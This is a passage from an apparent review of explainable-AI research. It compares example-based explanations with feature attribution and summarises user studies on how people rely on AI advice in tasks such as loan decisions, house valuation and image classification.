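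Some systems invent their examples, such as the counterfactuals in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues. Keane and colleagues add the semi-factual, which changes a case without changing the prediction. For example, even if a farmer doubled the fertiliser, the forecast for the grass would still be 23 tons. Invented cases can show how the model responds to changes, but they cannot reveal its errors because they have no true outcome to compare with the prediction.

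### Predictions, outcomes or both

Applicants A and B are the two nearest neighbours when job and debt have equal weight. The AI predicted that both would repay, as it now does for the present applicant, and both defaulted. What the officer can conclude from this depends on which of these facts are on the screen:

| Shown for each neighbour | What the officer sees | What the officer can conclude |
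|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction only | "Will repay" for both | The AI treats similar applicants alike |
| True outcome only | "Defaulted" for both | Similar applicants defaulted, but the AI may have foreseen it |
| Both | "Will repay" and "defaulted" for both | The AI has been wrong about similar applicants |

Showing similar examples with the model's predictions but not the actual outcomes can falsely reassure people. Three matching predictions look like independent agreement, but they all come from the same model and may share the same mistake.

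The true outcomes of similar examples are ambiguous without the AI's predictions for them. If the AI correctly predicted that A and B would default, it has found some difference between them and the present applicant, possibly a valid one. If it predicted that they would repay, it has probably missed something about applicants of this kind. The officer needs both outcomes and predictions to tell these situations apart, so *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* showed both.

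Seeing both does not make the decision easy. Participants in that study would have been right 63% of the time about incomes and 60% of the time about professions if they had always copied the nearest neighbour's true outcome. They would have done about as well by always following the AI, which was right in 62.5% of the cases they saw.

### How much two past errors should worry the officer

Suppose 20% of applicants fall in a region where the AI is wrong half the time, perhaps because it lacks some fact that matters there. For the other 80%, it is wrong 10% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. Suppose also that an applicant's two neighbours always come from the same region, and that the AI's errors within a region are independent.

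Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 are in the weak region. Both neighbours are errors for a quarter of them, which makes 50. Among the other 800, both neighbours are errors for one in a hundred, which makes 8. So 58 applicants come with two past errors. The AI is wrong about half of the 50 and a tenth of the 8, or 25.8 applicants, which is about 44% of the 58. The same method gives the other rows:

| Past errors among the two neighbours | Applicants per 1,000 | AI wrong about | Chance that the AI is wrong |
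|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 90 | 13% |
| One | 244 | 64 | 26% |
| Two | 58 | 26 | 44% |

Two past errors raise the chance that the AI is wrong from 18% to 44%. That is a fairly strong sign of unreliability, but the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong. An officer who automatically rejected its advice in all 58 cases would correct about 26 errors and introduce about 32. Even if the AI had been wrong on twenty neighbours in a row, the chance that it is wrong again could not go above 50%, because that is its error rate in its weakest region.

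The signal is useful if it prompts the officer to find out more, say by calling the applicant's employer. If this lets the officer decide correctly on 70% of these 58 applicants, the officer will make about eight more correct decisions per 1,000 than by following the AI. The benefit is limited partly because half of the AI's errors concern applicants whose neighbours give no sign of a problem.

The figures also depend on the two assumptions. If A and B both defaulted because the same factory closed, the second error adds little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, where the AI is always either right about both neighbours or wrong about both, seeing two errors raises the chance only to 32%. The evidence is even weaker if the search finds neighbours that do not belong to the applicant's region. The officer's estimate would also have been 26% instead of 44% if the display had included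 C, whom the AI judged correctly, in place of B. Which of the two appears depends on a weight that somebody chose when setting up the search.

Models usually make fewer mistakes on the cases they learned from than on new ones. If the similar examples come from the training data and appear with the finished model's predictions, users will usually see fewer errors than they should expect on new cases. Predictions the model made before the outcomes were known would be a better guide.

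### When neighbours differ in several ways at once

Applicant A had one more year in her job than the present applicant, and $1,000 more debt. The officer has to decide whether she was a better or a worse risk, and by how much. This is manageable with two features but mostly guesswork with ten, and an officer who wants to dismiss a worrying neighbour will always find some difference to justify it. Keane and Kenny suggest that when cases have thirty features or more, designers could show only the five that best predict the outcome. That shortens the list of differences but does not help anyone decide how much weight to give each one.

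To value a house, estate agents take the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each price for the ways in which that house differs. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this routine to explain an AI model's predictions. The method starts from a comparable and changes one attribute at a time until the comparable matches the house in question. At each step it adjusts the price according to the model, so the user can see roughly how much each difference changes the predicted price.

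A fixed rate per square foot would be simpler, but an extra room may be worth more in a small house than in a large one. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a path of short straight segments along the model's predictions. Their software looks for the path with the smallest total penalty:

L = λ_F·L_F + λ_S·L_S + λ_D·L_D + λ_M·L_M + λ_E·L_E

- L_F is large if the path departs from the model's predictions.
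- L_S is large if many attributes change at one step.
- L_D is large if the path changes the same attribute more than once.
- L_M is large if an attribute or the price moves one way and then back.
- L_E is large if some steps change the price much more than others.

Each λ sets the weight of its penalty. The last four penalties make the path easier to follow, but weighting them too heavily makes the path match the model less closely.

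In one of their examples, the house in question has 910 square feet of living area, and one comparable sold for $600,000:

| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

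A second comparable sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. The system averages the two adjusted prices, giving 46% of the weight to the first and 54% to the second because the second is more similar. The result is $620,200. Without the adjustments, the same weighted average would be $659,400. (The figures are rounded.)

Each step is a specific claim that the user can dispute. Few estate agents would value being a twentieth of a mile closer to downtown at $44,800, so that step is a reason to distrust either the model or the path. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, and this method shows only one order, whereas SHAP averages over all of them.

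The path also only approximates the model. The AI's predictions for the first comparable and the house differ by $49,800, but the adjustments add up to about $29,300. For the second comparable, the predictions differ by $125,400 and the adjustments add up to $47,700. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues compared methods on house prices, their method stayed closer to the AI's predictions than the alternatives did.

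The display includes both predictions and true prices, so users can also see the AI's past errors. The AI had predicted $554,400 and $630,000 for the two comparables, and each sold for more than predicted. That suggests its prediction of $504,600 for the present house may also be too low. In a preliminary study with 25 students, one participant raised an estimate because the AI had been too low on the comparables. Another found the past errors hard to use when some predictions were too high and others too low.

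For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people through Prolific to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person used one of four displays:

- comparables without adjustments
- comparables with a straight-line trend fitted through them
- comparables with adjustments from a simple linear model
- comparables with the step-by-step adjustments

The number of comparables varied from one to four. For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. The researchers took the middle of the range as the person's estimate and its width as a measure of precision.

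People shown step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors than people shown the other three displays (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another, so simple linear adjustments brought no measurable benefit over examples alone. Adding a second comparable reduced errors and narrowed the ranges. Adding a third or fourth did not narrow the ranges further, and errors were larger with four comparables than with three (p = 0.0014).

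The experiment is good evidence that adjusted examples lead to better estimates than unadjusted ones, but weaker evidence that people understood the AI better. The screen showed a combined estimate, and in the researchers' separate tests on house prices, the step-by-step method produced the most accurate one. Participants who saw that method could therefore have done better just by copying a more accurate number than the other displays showed. One student in the preliminary study said they followed the system's figure. Nobody in the main experiment saw the AI's prediction without examples, so the results do not show whether adding examples of any kind leads to better estimates than the prediction alone.

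Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one attribute at a time because they work that way themselves. One objected that the houses along the path do not exist and have no market price, so basing each adjustment on the one before could add uncertainty. The professionals also said that finding enough similar houses is difficult, a step the method assumes has already been done.

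## What direct comparisons found with tables and texts

The house-price experiment with adjusted comparables compared different ways of showing examples. Comparing examples with feature attribution requires an experiment in which people do the same task with one or the other, ideally alongside a group that sees only the AI's prediction. Four experiments with tables or texts compared the two. Attribution did better on one of two tasks in one experiment, examples did better in another, and the other two found no significant difference in accuracy.

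### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Wang and Yin ran the largest of the four comparisons. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending task than the tree task.

Everyone judged 32 cases, some where the model was confident and some where it was not. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw one of four kinds:

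- feature importance, which usually means a ranking of the features for the model as a whole
- feature contribution, the local kind of attribution that LIME and SHAP produce
- nearest neighbours
- counterfactuals

Wang and Yin judged each kind of explanation by how well it helped people understand the model, recognise when the model is uncertain, and calibrate their trust. For trust calibration, they sorted behaviour into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond closely to appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance.

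Wang and Yin concluded that on reoffending, feature contribution met more of the three aims than the other kinds of explanation did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration. On forest cover, many of the explanations met none of the aims. In an extended version from 2022, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, feature contribution again did better on reoffending, whether the model was simple or complex. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, report that attribution helped people both to accept right predictions and to reject wrong ones. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they report that only attribution improved reliance.

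The difference between the tasks fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to find fault with an explanation. Most people have a view on how much earlier convictions should count when predicting reoffending, but not on how much soil type should count when predicting spruce. But the tasks also used different data and participants, so familiarity is a plausible but unproven reason for the difference. The pilot measured how much people thought they knew, and confident beliefs about who reoffends can be wrong.

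Later papers describe these results in ways that are hard to reconcile. Casolin and colleagues cite the study as showing that attribution helped people reject wrong advice. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* lists it among studies in which people followed wrong advice more often with attribution than with the prediction alone. A study with two tasks, four explanations and three aims is hard to summarize in one sentence, and some of the apparent disagreement in this field probably comes from such summaries.

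### Three ways to overrule the AI

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a much smaller study. Its 26 participants thought aloud while they worked on a video call. The researchers recruited them through Twitter and the internal message boards of a large technology company. Nearly three quarters had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI, so they were far from typical users.

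Half of the participants used a table of facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read an online biography and guessed whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. After five practice cases with feedback, everyone decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same 16 cases in a new order with the AI's predictions. Eight came with LIME scores, shown as bars for incomes and as highlighted words for biographies. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours, each labelled with the AI's prediction and the true outcome.

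| Task | No AI | Attribution | Examples | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With examples, people using the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on both tasks. Their improvement over people working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite significant for incomes (p = 0.07). Attribution made no significant difference to overall accuracy on either task. Each task had 13 participants, and the researchers call these tests exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values.

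Nobody in this study saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so it is hard to separate the effect of attribution from the effect of the prediction itself. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with attribution than they had alone (p = 0.09 for incomes and below 0.01 for biographies), but a wrong prediction without an explanation would probably have misled some of them too. The comparison between attribution and examples is more reliable because people saw the AI's prediction with both.

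From what participants said, the researchers identified three routes by which people came to overrule the AI:

1. They had a strong view of their own about the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and decided to ignore the AI's prediction about one.
2. They used what they knew about the features to find fault with the explanation. With attribution, this meant disagreeing with a weight. With examples, it meant deciding that a neighbour was not really similar, or that some difference pointed to another answer.
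3. They recognised a limitation of the AI, especially an unreliability signal, such as a wrong prediction for a neighbour.

A person can take any of these routes and still be wrong. The researchers also warn that spoken comments cannot show which route caused a decision.

Attribution seemed to weaken the first route. People looking at scores more often said they had no strong view, partly because the coloured words distracted them from the rest of a biography. In the income task, participants looking at scores switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one eight times, and in five of those cases they said they were unsure and deferred to the AI. In the biography task, this happened ten times, and in four of those cases the participant disagreed with the explanation but still followed the advice.

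On the second route, participants sometimes disputed the exact size of a score. A few rejected correct advice, and with it their own correct answer, because a score looked too large or too small. Examples didn't require them to judge exact amounts, and participants sometimes learned from them. One participant saw that a biography resembled those of two professors because all three mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and correctly rejected the AI's answer, "teacher".

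The paper breaks the decisions down by whether the AI was right and whether the person had been right when working alone. Adding up its counts for the two tasks gives the following:

| AI's prediction | Person's answer without AI | Right in the end with attribution | Right in the end with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
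| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

Attribution did better than examples only when the AI was right and the person had at first been wrong. In those cases, participants' final answers were correct 71% of the time with attribution and 62% with examples. Participants who switched had found nothing to object to in the scores, or had no strong view of their own. The same readiness to defer lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong.

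When the AI was right, people gave 114 correct final answers out of 130 with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave 34 out of 78 with examples and only 16 with attribution, so the whole advantage of examples came from those cases. Luck played a small part, since participants had answered 38 of those cases correctly before they saw examples and 31 before they saw attribution scores. At the success rates for attribution in the table, that difference would account for only two or three of the 18 extra correct answers.

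### When the AI was wrong about both neighbours

The third route explains most of this advantage. Participants readily noticed when the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, and most of those who saw this then looked for reasons to reject its prediction. The paper's counts, again added up over the two tasks, show how much depended on these cases:

| Neighbours that the AI got wrong | Decisions | AI right | Participant right |
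|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 126 | 93 | 96 |
| One | 59 | 37 | 32 |
| Both | 23 | 0 | 20 |
| All decisions | 208 | 130 | 148 |

Participants with examples gave 18 more correct answers than the AI did. They gained 20 when both neighbours were wrong and three when neither was, but lost five when only one was. In eight of the 23 decisions with two wrong neighbours, the participant's first answer had also been wrong, yet in seven of those the participant still reached the right one. In a yes-or-no task, people who distrust a wrong AI answer can correct it by choosing the other option. The biography task had five professions to choose from, so people also had to find the right alternative, which the neighbours' true professions could suggest.

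One wrong neighbour was not a useful warning that the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 22 of those 59 decisions (37%), almost exactly its error rate over all the cases shown. But a wrong neighbour still put some people off right advice. In the income task, participants who started with a wrong answer saw right advice with one wrong neighbour six times, and they kept their wrong answer every time.

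Two wrong neighbours were a much better signal of a wrong prediction than LIME weights that nearly cancel. In the income task, they accompanied 13 of the 39 wrong predictions and none of the 65 right ones. The signal would probably still be useful with a more ordinary mix of right and wrong predictions. At the model's usual accuracy of 80.8%, about 192 of 1,000 predictions would be wrong, and a third of those, 64, would carry the signal. Rejecting every prediction with the signal would help unless at least 64 of the 808 right predictions (about 8%) carried it too. By the same calculation, rejecting predictions with nearly cancelling weights would clearly not help.

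The evidence is still limited. It comes from 23 decisions, which may not be independent because several participants may have faced the same case. The study also doesn't show that people needed to see the neighbours. A one-line warning that the AI had been wrong about the two most similar people might have worked as well, and would have been much quicker to read.

Participants did not clearly prefer the explanation that helped them more. Eleven preferred attribution, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred attribution had made more accurate decisions with examples. They liked that the scores were easier to take in, and some said the highlighting guided their attention or sped up their reading.

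The researchers expected examples to be especially useful to people who know little about a task, because the third route requires no expertise. The five participants with the lowest scores when working alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%. But people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and 52.5% is still below the 62.5% they would have reached by always following the AI.

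### Two larger experiments without a winner

Some participants in the think-aloud study suggested highlighting how each example differed from the present case. Cau and Spano used such a display in their loan experiment. People in the example group saw the three most similar earlier applications, with highlights on every value that differed from the present applicant's. They also saw the AI's prediction for each earlier application, but not whether the applicant had repaid.

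The other groups saw no AI advice, the advice alone, or the advice with SHAP scores, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. All the groups that saw the advice also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Each of the 288 participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided another eight without feedback. The AI was correct on five of those last eight.

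Cau and Spano planned five main tests in advance, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by five and required p-values below 0.01. They predicted that attribution would lead to the most accurate decisions, because it gives a quick overview, whereas comparing several rows of a table takes work. They expected people shown examples to follow whatever the AI had predicted for most of the neighbours.

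No kind of explanation met that threshold for accuracy, though attribution came fairly close (p = 0.0349) and counterfactuals came closer (p = 0.0149). Direct comparisons between pairs of groups also found no significant differences. With about 48 people per group and eight decisions each, the study could have missed a modest benefit, so this does not show that the explanations were equally good. By contrast, the odds that a participant agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high.

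After the planned tests, Cau and Spano looked for patterns in the data, and the most striking ones concerned counterfactuals. People who saw them were more likely to follow correct advice and found those cases easier. Their accuracy also improved, but how much depended on whether the advice was correct. Under the usual interpretation, the two estimates for accuracy (0.87 for counterfactuals, and −0.84 for their combination with correct advice) indicate a clear improvement when the AI was wrong and almost no change when it was right, which would be very useful if the result proved reliable.

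But all participants saw the same eight applications, so any finding about wrong advice depends on just three of them. The researchers also examined many combinations of explanation, confidence and correctness, which makes chance findings more likely. In their abstract, they credit counterfactuals with better accuracy overall, although the planned test did not establish this. The result justifies another experiment on counterfactuals.

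Similar examples had no measurable effect in these later analyses, although they looked almost the same on the screen as the counterfactuals. Eleven participants called them easy to understand or a fast way to compare applications, and another eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. One participant said the examples made deciding easy but was "not sure about their reliability". The display left out the true outcomes, so this participant could not check whether the examples were reliable.

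The second large experiment used short texts. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 286 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. Before each question, participants read a paragraph about the person, from which they had to infer, for instance, what that person would prefer or do next. A virtual agent suggested answers, which were right for nine of the 14 questions in the main part of the experiment.

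Silva and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of eight groups. One saw no explanation, one saw a relevance score for each feature of the scenario, and one saw three short earlier scenarios with their answers. The other five groups each saw one of the following: counterfactuals, decision trees, probabilities, the percentage of experts choosing each answer, or a sentence naming the most relevant feature. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves and tested them in pilot studies. When the agent was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported its answer.

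The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, reported trust, time taken or how often they followed the agent's correct or incorrect advice. Average trust was 66.2 with similar scenarios, 61.8 with feature scores and 63.1 with no explanation. The first two averages differ by nearly half a standard deviation, but with about 36 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could not reliably distinguish a real difference of that size from chance.

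Participants also rated how understandable and useful the explanations were, on a scale from 30 to 210. The ratings were 172 for similar scenarios and 167 for feature scores, both significantly higher than the 145 for the table of probabilities. Ratings correlated positively with trust (0.56) but only slightly with accuracy (0.15). People who found the explanations clearer did not follow the advice more often.

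These handwritten explanations are weak evidence about software that retrieves real cases. Such software might retrieve a past case that the agent had got wrong, or one whose outcome contradicted its suggestion, whereas Silva and colleagues' scenarios always supported the suggestion. Participants also could not learn how reliable any one agent was, because they were told that a different agent answered each question.

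In their literature review, Casolin and colleagues report that Du and colleagues found no significant difference between attribution and examples in how often people in a clinical setting accepted recommendations. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed wrong advice from a confident AI more often with examples than with attribution or rules. So examples do not reliably protect people from wrong advice and can make it more persuasive.

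### Did the examples make the difference?

The think-aloud study offers an explanation for the conflict. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, so the examples could never reveal a past mistake. They also always showed one example from the class the model now predicted and one from the other class, so one of the two might not be very similar to the current case, even if closer examples existed.

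A fifth experiment made the comparison with unlabelled examples. Casolin and colleagues used photographs of birds instead of tables or texts, and randomly assigned 274 people to see an AI's suggested species alone, with a SHAP heatmap, with the two nearest training photographs, or with those two photographs overlaid with heatmaps. They did not show the true species or the AI's predictions for the training photographs, because a heatmap does not contain that information. Participants named the bird in each of 12 photographs, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the birds.

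| What people saw | Switched to right advice when wrong at first | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs, with or without heatmaps, switched to correct advice significantly more often than people who saw only heatmaps. But they also gave up correct answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. These effects roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations led to higher final accuracy than the suggestion alone. Casolin and colleagues chose these comparisons after collecting the data, so they are also exploratory.

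Most of the similar photographs showed the species that the AI had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, participants therefore usually saw two birds of the wrong species that resembled the one in question, and these did not reveal the error. In a second task, people guessed what the AI would suggest for new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it suggested, people guessed its suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often with examples than with heatmaps.

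The five experiments line up as follows:

| Experiment | Task and number of people | Compared with | Examples shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending (782), forest cover (561) | Prediction only | One from each predicted class, both predicted correctly | Attribution better on reoffending; many kinds of no use on forest cover |
| *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* | Income (13), biographies (13) | No AI | Two nearest, with predictions and true outcomes | Examples more accurate on both tasks |
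| Cau and Spano | Loans (288) | No AI, prediction only | Three nearest, with predictions | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Silva and colleagues | Questions about short texts (286) | Prediction only | Three written by the researchers, with answers | No significant difference in accuracy, trust or reliance |
| Casolin and colleagues | Bird photographs (274) | Prediction only | Two nearest, without labels | Nearly equal accuracy; examples made people follow right advice more often |

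Examples clearly helped people reject wrong advice in only one of the five experiments, which was also the only one where the examples could reveal that the AI had been wrong before. This supports the idea that examples help by revealing the AI's past errors, but the experiment was also by far the smallest. Its participants knew a lot about machine learning and had to think aloud in front of a researcher, and either of these could have made them examine the examples more carefully than crowd workers would.

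The study's data allow a rough check. When the AI had been right about both neighbours, participants saw no past mistakes, much like Wang and Yin's participants. The AI's present prediction was wrong in 33 of those decisions, and participants answered nine of them (27%) correctly. With attribution, participants answered 21% of the AI's wrong cases correctly. Most of the advantage of examples therefore disappears when no past mistakes are visible. But the study did not randomly assign which cases had neighbours the AI had misjudged, and the AI's errors may have been easier to spot in cases with two such neighbours for other reasons.

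Differences in how researchers selected and labelled the examples also cannot explain why attribution looked helpful in one experiment and harmful in another. Part of the reason may be that Wang and Yin compared attribution with the prediction alone, while the think-aloud study compared it with no AI. Attribution could improve on the prediction alone and still, when the AI is wrong, leave people worse off than they would be without its advice.

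None of these experiments isolates the effect of the labels. To do that, researchers would show everyone the same cases and neighbours, and randomly vary whether each neighbour came with the AI's prediction, the true outcome, both or neither. Another group could be given only the prediction and the number of nearest cases the AI had got wrong. If that group rejected wrong advice as often as the group with fully labelled neighbours, the benefit would come from knowing the AI's track record on similar cases, and people would not need to study the cases themselves.

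## What comparisons found with images

Similar examples should work better with images than with loan applications. Comparing two applicants means weighing several differences in a table, but most people can see at a glance that two birds have different markings. Feature attribution is less informative with images, because a saliency map only marks a region, while a bar labelled "debt" names the feature that counted. If a Grad-CAM map highlights a bird's head, users cannot tell whether the model has mistaken the beak for that of another species.

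Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and described this limit as knowing "where" but not "what". Plain saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. Müller warns against reading much into such percentages, because a study counts even if the effect appeared in only one of its conditions. The kind of task made a clearer difference. Saliency maps often helped people discover that a model relied on the wrong part of its images, such as the snow behind the wolves, but rarely helped them classify the images themselves.

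Neither kind of explanation improved final accuracy in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues. Examples had an advantage in other image experiments, but it depended on how different the possible answers looked.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay people through Prolific. Half of them judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection covering 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The other half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw 30 photographs with the AI's label and its confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of the following:

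- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that most support the AI's label
- an "object heatmap", in which a separate program highlighted the most noticeable object without using the AI at all
- the three most similar training photographs from the class the AI had predicted

The AI had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the AI mislabel them. The AI mislabelled about two thirds of the images overall, a far higher error rate than in normal use.

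| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, AI right | ImageNet, AI wrong | Dogs, all | Dogs, AI right | Dogs, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Object heatmap | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
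| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

The "all" columns include the adversarial images, and the other columns cover only unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, people shown neighbours were significantly more accurate than people shown Grad-CAM or object heatmaps. On dog images, people shown neighbours were significantly less accurate than people shown only the label and confidence.

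On ImageNet, neighbours seem to have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. Rejecting more often could also have raised people's scores, since so many labels were wrong, but it does not explain the advantage of neighbours. On the unaltered photographs, half of which had correct labels, people with neighbours accepted 63.6% of the labels, slightly more than the 62.3% that people accepted without an explanation. They were also more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They rejected more of the adversarial images, about 75% compared with 71%, but all of those had wrong labels. The effect was small, and with just over 30 people per group, differences of two to four points could be due to chance.

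Showing people similar examples made them more trusting of an AI's labels for photographs of dogs. They accepted 73.4% of the labels on unaltered photographs, compared with 66.7% without an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

Whether that trade-off is bad depends on how often the AI is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. People shown neighbours did best on dogs, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and people with heatmaps or no explanation did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, this adjustment removed most of the neighbours' lead over heatmaps. Neighbours and the best heatmap each raised accuracy by about four points, from 84.8% with the confidence score alone.

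People who saw the object heatmap caught the most wrong labels on dogs, even though the heatmap had no connection to the AI's decision. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the heatmaps, which led people to reject more labels, including right ones. A high score on wrong advice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong.

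Individual photographs suggest that neighbours help people reject a wrong label when they look visibly different from the picture being labelled. When the AI labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When it labelled an Eskimo dog "malamute", the neighbours looked almost the same as the dog in the picture, which made the wrong label seem correct. Heatmaps highlighted the main part of the animal in both cases. Neighbours also helped people accept some correct labels that the AI gave with low confidence, such as one for a partly hidden African hunting dog.

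All participants, including those given no explanation, saw a definition and three typical photographs of the predicted class before each decision. The neighbours' advantage on ImageNet must therefore have come from seeing closer matches, seeing more pictures, or having the pictures on the screen while deciding, and not simply from learning what the class looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. The groups were tiny, but the results don't suggest that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its heatmaps more useful for this task.

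### Picking mushrooms

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022), 501 participants decided whether to trust an AI's classification of mushrooms, a task in which a mistake could be fatal in real life. Different groups saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, nearest neighbours, or concept explanations, which describe the visual features that parts of the network respond to. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall. A journal version of the study appeared in 2024.

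The effects varied by mushroom. All three kinds of explanation seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. The same kind of explanation can therefore help people notice one mistake but make them miss another, and its average effect depends on which mushrooms the researchers include.

Choosing the test items can involve a lot of judgement. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes how the team looked through hundreds of images, predictions and explanations to choose items for an earlier experiment, using only species with known lookalikes. The 410 participants in that experiment saw a made-up phone app that listed the most likely species, with a probability for each and whether it was edible. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and, for each listed species, the most similar training photograph. Those who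 saw these explanations made significantly more correct decisions than those who didn't, but the experiment could not show which kind had helped because they were always shown together.

The app also showed neighbours from more than one class, while Nguyen and colleagues took all three from the predicted class. If the AI's first guess is an edible parasol mushroom and its second is a death cap, a photograph of each lets the user compare the two directly, whereas three photographs of parasols would show only what the first guess looks like.

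### Marking the parts that match

A neighbour shows what the model treats as similar, but not which parts of the two pictures it matched. A user might think that the birds have similar wings when the model matched the branches they were sitting on. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, combined the "where" of a heatmap with the "what" of an example. Their classifiers work in three steps:

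1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the new image as a whole.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 49 patches, match patches between the new image and each of the 50, and rank the 50 again by their five best matches.
3. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The explanation shows up to five of these neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. One version of the classifier, EMD-Corr, first measures the similarity of every possible pair of patches and then works out the best overall matching. The other, CHM-Corr, first finds a partner for each patch and then measures how similar the partners are. In both, the boxed matches determined the new ranking, whereas the neighbours in the 2021 study came from a search after the AI had made its prediction.

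The researchers tested the explanations on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 people per group. People again accepted or rejected the AI's label, and half of the labels were wrong. Some saw the neighbours with boxes and others saw the same neighbours without them, so the difference between these groups shows the effect of the boxes alone.

The boxes raised accuracy on birds from 65.7% to 69.7% with CHM-Corr and from 64.1% to 67.6% with EMD-Corr. Both improvements were significant. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, where people who saw no explanation did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw ordinary neighbours. That gap seems to contradict the 2021 result. The 2021 study is better evidence about ordinary neighbours on ImageNet because all its groups judged the same AI, while each group in the 2022 study judged a different classifier's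 labels on different images.

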